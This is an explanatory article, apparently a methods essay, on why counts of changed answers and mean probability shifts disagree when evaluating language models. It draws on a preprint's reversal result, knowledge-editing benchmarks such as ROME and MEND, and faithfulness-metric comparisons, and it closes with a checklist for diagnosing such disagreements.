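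The second explanation was that raw probability is the wrong quantity to measure, because a choice depends on an option's margin over its strongest competitor. If an option falls from 0.30 to 0.28 while the leader falls from 0.40 to 0.27, the option has lost probability but now ranks first. Rastogi therefore measured margins, but they moved in the same direction as the probabilities, with a difference of −0.040 (interval −0.078 to −0.003), so the conflict remained.

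The third possible explanation was that a few large moves dominate the mean. If so, most items should favour the rival, as the choices do. But 181 items moved in the rival's favour and 226 moved against it, so the majority moved in the same direction as the mean.

These tests do not rule out the simpler possibility that the rival is sometimes already close to first place. Suppose one edit moves 0.02 of probability from the leader to the rival on each of ten items, and another moves 0.04 from the leader to the third option. On one item the rival starts at 0.45 and the leader at 0.46, so the first edit puts the rival first. On the other nine, neither option comes close to the lead. The choice count favours the rival by 1 to 0, although the third option gains more probability on every item. This disagreement requires neither a ceiling nor unusually large changes in probability.

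To control for starting points, Rastogi kept only items where the two options' initial probabilities were both above 0.01 and within a factor of three of each other. Among these 87 items, the irrelevant sentence still moved more choices at the rival, by 8 to 1 (uncorrected p = 0.039). Among items within a factor of 1.5, the count was 4 to 0, too few to be significant. The effect may not depend entirely on the rival's higher initial probability, but 85 of the 87 items came from Llama.

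A smaller check on Phi-3.5-mini and Granite-3.0-8B also suggests that a head start is not the whole explanation. In that check, the missing fact moved choices more often at the third option, while the probabilities pointed to the rival. A rival that starts closer to first place should have the advantage in choices.

### Two prompts and two sets of items

Rank and probability can't conflict for single tokens in one next-token distribution, but Rastogi takes choices and probabilities from different distributions. The choice comes from the model's free-text answer, and the probability from a second prompt that asks for a single letter. Earlier studies of written answers found that these two readings often differ even without an intervention. The wording of the second prompt also matters. On one model, an earlier version of the letter prompt, which Rastogi discarded, changed the edited option's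 probability by an order of magnitude on 178 to 207 of 504 readings.

The two measures also cover different items. In the six-option part, the choice results use 547 to 551 items per comparison, and the probability results use 403 to 412. A probability reading was usable only if the software found every option's letter among the model's top tokens, and for one model it did so in only 32.8 per cent of readings. If the three models supplied equal numbers of items, that model would provide a third of the choice data but only about 14 per cent of the probability data. Rastogi reports that the model's missing readings are not random. In another part of the same run, a reasoning model gave no usable probabilities because its first token always opened a reasoning passage.

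The reversal is therefore not purely a conflict between rank and probability. One could test this by ranking the letters in the single-letter prompt before and after each edit. If the rival also became the top letter there more often, the difference between counting and averaging would be enough to explain the reversal. If the third option became the top letter more often, the difference between the prompts would be the more likely cause.

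The paper is also a single-author preprint that uses one English dataset and small open models. The reversal is worth taking seriously because the choice result holds when any single model is removed. The reversal still needs to be replicated with both measures taken from the same prompt.

### Facts that win by a little

An older example of reporting two measures together comes from research on knowledge editing, which tries to make a model state a new fact without retraining it from scratch. Here both measures come from the same probabilities. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared several editing methods on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They reported how often the new answer was more probable than the old one after the edit, and the mean difference between the two probabilities. They repeated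 both measures on paraphrases of the edited prompt.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements, with gaps in percentage points. MEND and KE use a second network to predict changes to the model's weights. Constrained fine-tuning trains one layer on the new fact while limiting how much its weights can change. ROME, the paper's own method, rewrites one feedforward layer.

| Editor | New answer ahead | Mean gap | New answer ahead, paraphrases | Mean gap, paraphrases |
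|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | −4.8 | 24.7% | −5.0 |
| KE | 84.3% | 33.9 | 75.4% | 14.6 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 70.9 | 65.4% | 12.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 91.5 | 48.7% | 28.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.9 | 96.4% | 62.7 |

On paraphrases, MEND makes the new answer more probable than the old one about two times in three, but the new answer's mean lead is only 12.2 points. Before editing, the old answer led by 5 points on average, so a small shift in probability could reverse the order on many prompts. The two averages don't show how evenly the shift was spread across prompts. MEND's figures fit leads of about 19 points on prompts where the new answer leads and near-ties on the rest. They also fit leads of 50 points where it leads and deficits of 59 on the rest.

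KE and constrained fine-tuning swap places on paraphrases depending on the measure. KE puts the new answer ahead far more often, while constrained fine-tuning has twice the mean gap. The explanation must be that its wins are larger. If w is the mean lead on wins and l is the mean deficit on losses, then, ignoring ties,

mean gap = (share won) × w − (share lost) × l

For constrained fine-tuning, w is smallest when l is zero, which gives 28.9 / 0.487, or about 59 points. For KE, w is largest when l is 100 points, which gives (14.6 + 24.6) / 0.754, or about 52. So constrained fine-tuning has the larger average winning margin whatever the values of l. KE puts the new answer ahead on a reworded prompt more often, but constrained fine-tuning gives it a larger average lead when the prompts count equally.

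A small gap doesn't always mean that the edit failed. Meng and colleagues also tested facts about similar subjects, which the edit should leave unchanged. After a ROME edit, the true answer led on 75.4 per cent of those prompts, by a mean of 4.2 points. Both figures were already low in the unedited model, at 78.1 per cent and 5.0 points.

### How researchers evaluate edits now

Neither of these scores requires the model to write the new fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) compared the older probability criterion with one that requires the model to produce the new answer, and not the old one, within 50 generated tokens. After 1,000 edits, MEND's success rate was 51.5 per cent under the probability criterion and 1.8 per cent under the generation criterion. For IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, the figures were 68.8 and 0.4 per cent. A damaged model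 that ordered the two answers at random would pass the probability criterion about half the time, so 51.5 per cent is weak evidence that an edit worked.

Many later evaluations scored tokens rather than comparing two answers, but they fed the model the correct previous tokens (teacher forcing) and cut its output to the length of the correct answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let edited models write until they stopped, and had another language model judge the answers. Average success was 38.5 per cent on their new set of questions, against about 96 per cent in the earlier literature. The change in evaluation method caused most of the drop, since average success on the 2022 paper's dataset fell from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent.

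For ROME on Llama-3-8B, without task instructions in the prompt, turning off teacher forcing lowered the token-match score only from 0.985 to 0.967. Letting the model continue past the target length lowered the judge's score much more, from 0.954 to 0.478. Edited models often repeated the answer or added irrelevant or false statements. A low score under free generation can therefore mean either that the edit failed or that the model gave the new answer and then wrote something wrong.

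Testing edits with free generation has since become common. *EtCon* (2025) uses a judge model to evaluate complete answers, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats ordinary token-by-token generation as a core test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores the new fact, its paraphrases and similar subjects from generated text instead of probabilities. But *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that judges can be biased when the target is fewer than five tokens in an output of up to 512 tokens, and that judging the text doesn't show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model.

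### Binary and continuous tests of explanations

Tests of whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning behind the answer, can also either count changed answers or measure shifts in probability. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed comparing such tests by their diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score.

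Calculating it requires pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* creates them with knowledge editing. One version of a model receives the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

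The researchers then corrupted each explanation, for example by replacing it with filler or cutting it short, and recorded the model's answer. The binary metrics record whether the answer changed, and the continuous metrics measure how much the original answer's score changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the continuous version had higher diagnosticity in all 16 combinations of metric and task. When filler replaced the explanations for fact-checking questions, for example, the continuous version's diagnosticity was 0.824, compared with 0.008 for the binary version.

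The size of that advantage depends partly on how the paper treats ties. A metric gets credit only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher. Most corruptions don't change the answer, so the binary metric usually gives both explanations the same score and gets no credit. A metric that always tied would have a diagnosticity of 0, although breaking its ties at random would give 0.5.

If ties earn half credit, a binary metric that orders a share r of the pairs correctly can score at most (1 + r) / 2, which it reaches when all the other pairs are ties. For filler on fact-checking, this limit is 0.504, far below the continuous score of 0.824. For paraphrasing on the same task, the binary score of 0.278 could rise to 0.639, above the continuous score of 0.561. The continuous version beats the limit in seven of the 16 comparisons. In the other nine, the treatment of ties could account for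 its whole advantage.

Many of the continuous scores are also close to chance. Five of the 16 are below 0.5, and the best score on multi-step reasoning questions is 0.515. The experiment is evidence that continuous metrics separate more pairs, but weaker evidence that they usually separate them correctly.

The continuous scores also depend heavily on the model. With filler on fact-checking, the metric scored 0.824 on Qwen2.5-7B but 0.280 on Gemma-2-9B, where it selected the wrong explanation most of the time. With the explanation cut short, it scored 0.752 and 0.416, respectively. The researchers suggest that unusual input, such as a sentence that stops halfway, may lower a model's confidence whether or not the explanation is faithful.

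Rastogi cites this work for the claim that continuous metrics are more diagnostic but more sensitive to the model. The greater sensitivity is harder to establish, because the direct comparison between versions used only Qwen. The main results cover both models, but the two binary metrics in them scored below 0.08 everywhere, which leaves little room for differences between models.

Both kinds of metric remain in use. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes internal features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first, then measures how far the answer's probability falls. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) counts how often a decision matches what the model's intermediate steps imply, before and after an intervention changes those steps. If the probability falls but the decision stays the same, the first kind of test can detect an influence that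 the second misses.

### An order of checks

These cases suggest checking the data first when the measures disagree, because a mismatch in the data can make later comparisons meaningless.

1. Use the same prompt and the same items. Drop every item that lacks either reading, and take rank and probability from one distribution. For single tokens, the two must then agree on every item, so any exception points to a mistake in the code or the data. If the conflict disappears at this stage, the cause was the prompt or the missing items.

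2. Check for alternative spellings, shared first tokens and errors in the rule that extracts the choice from a written answer. Rastogi's original software recorded an option that the model had just rejected as its choice in 17.1 per cent of the responses where the error could be checked. Without the correction, six of the twelve choice comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four.

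3. Record the baseline and the margin. Comparing items with similar starting margins tests whether one location produces more changed choices only because its option was already closer to winning.

4. Look at the individual items before calculating a mean. Count the rises and falls, check their sizes, and separate the items where the choice changed from those where it didn't. If the probability rises on a few close items and falls slightly on many others, the count and the mean can both be correct. If it falls on the same items where the option becomes the model's choice, the next thing to examine is the margin over the other options, or the extraction of the choice if the margin doesn't explain it.

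5. Calculate the results for each model before pooling them. In the six-option part of Rastogi's run, both measures favoured the missing fact over the irrelevant sentence at the third option. But the choice result depended on Mistral-7B, and without it the p-value rose to 0.30, while the probability result depended on Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled measures agreed in direction, although different models were responsible for each result.
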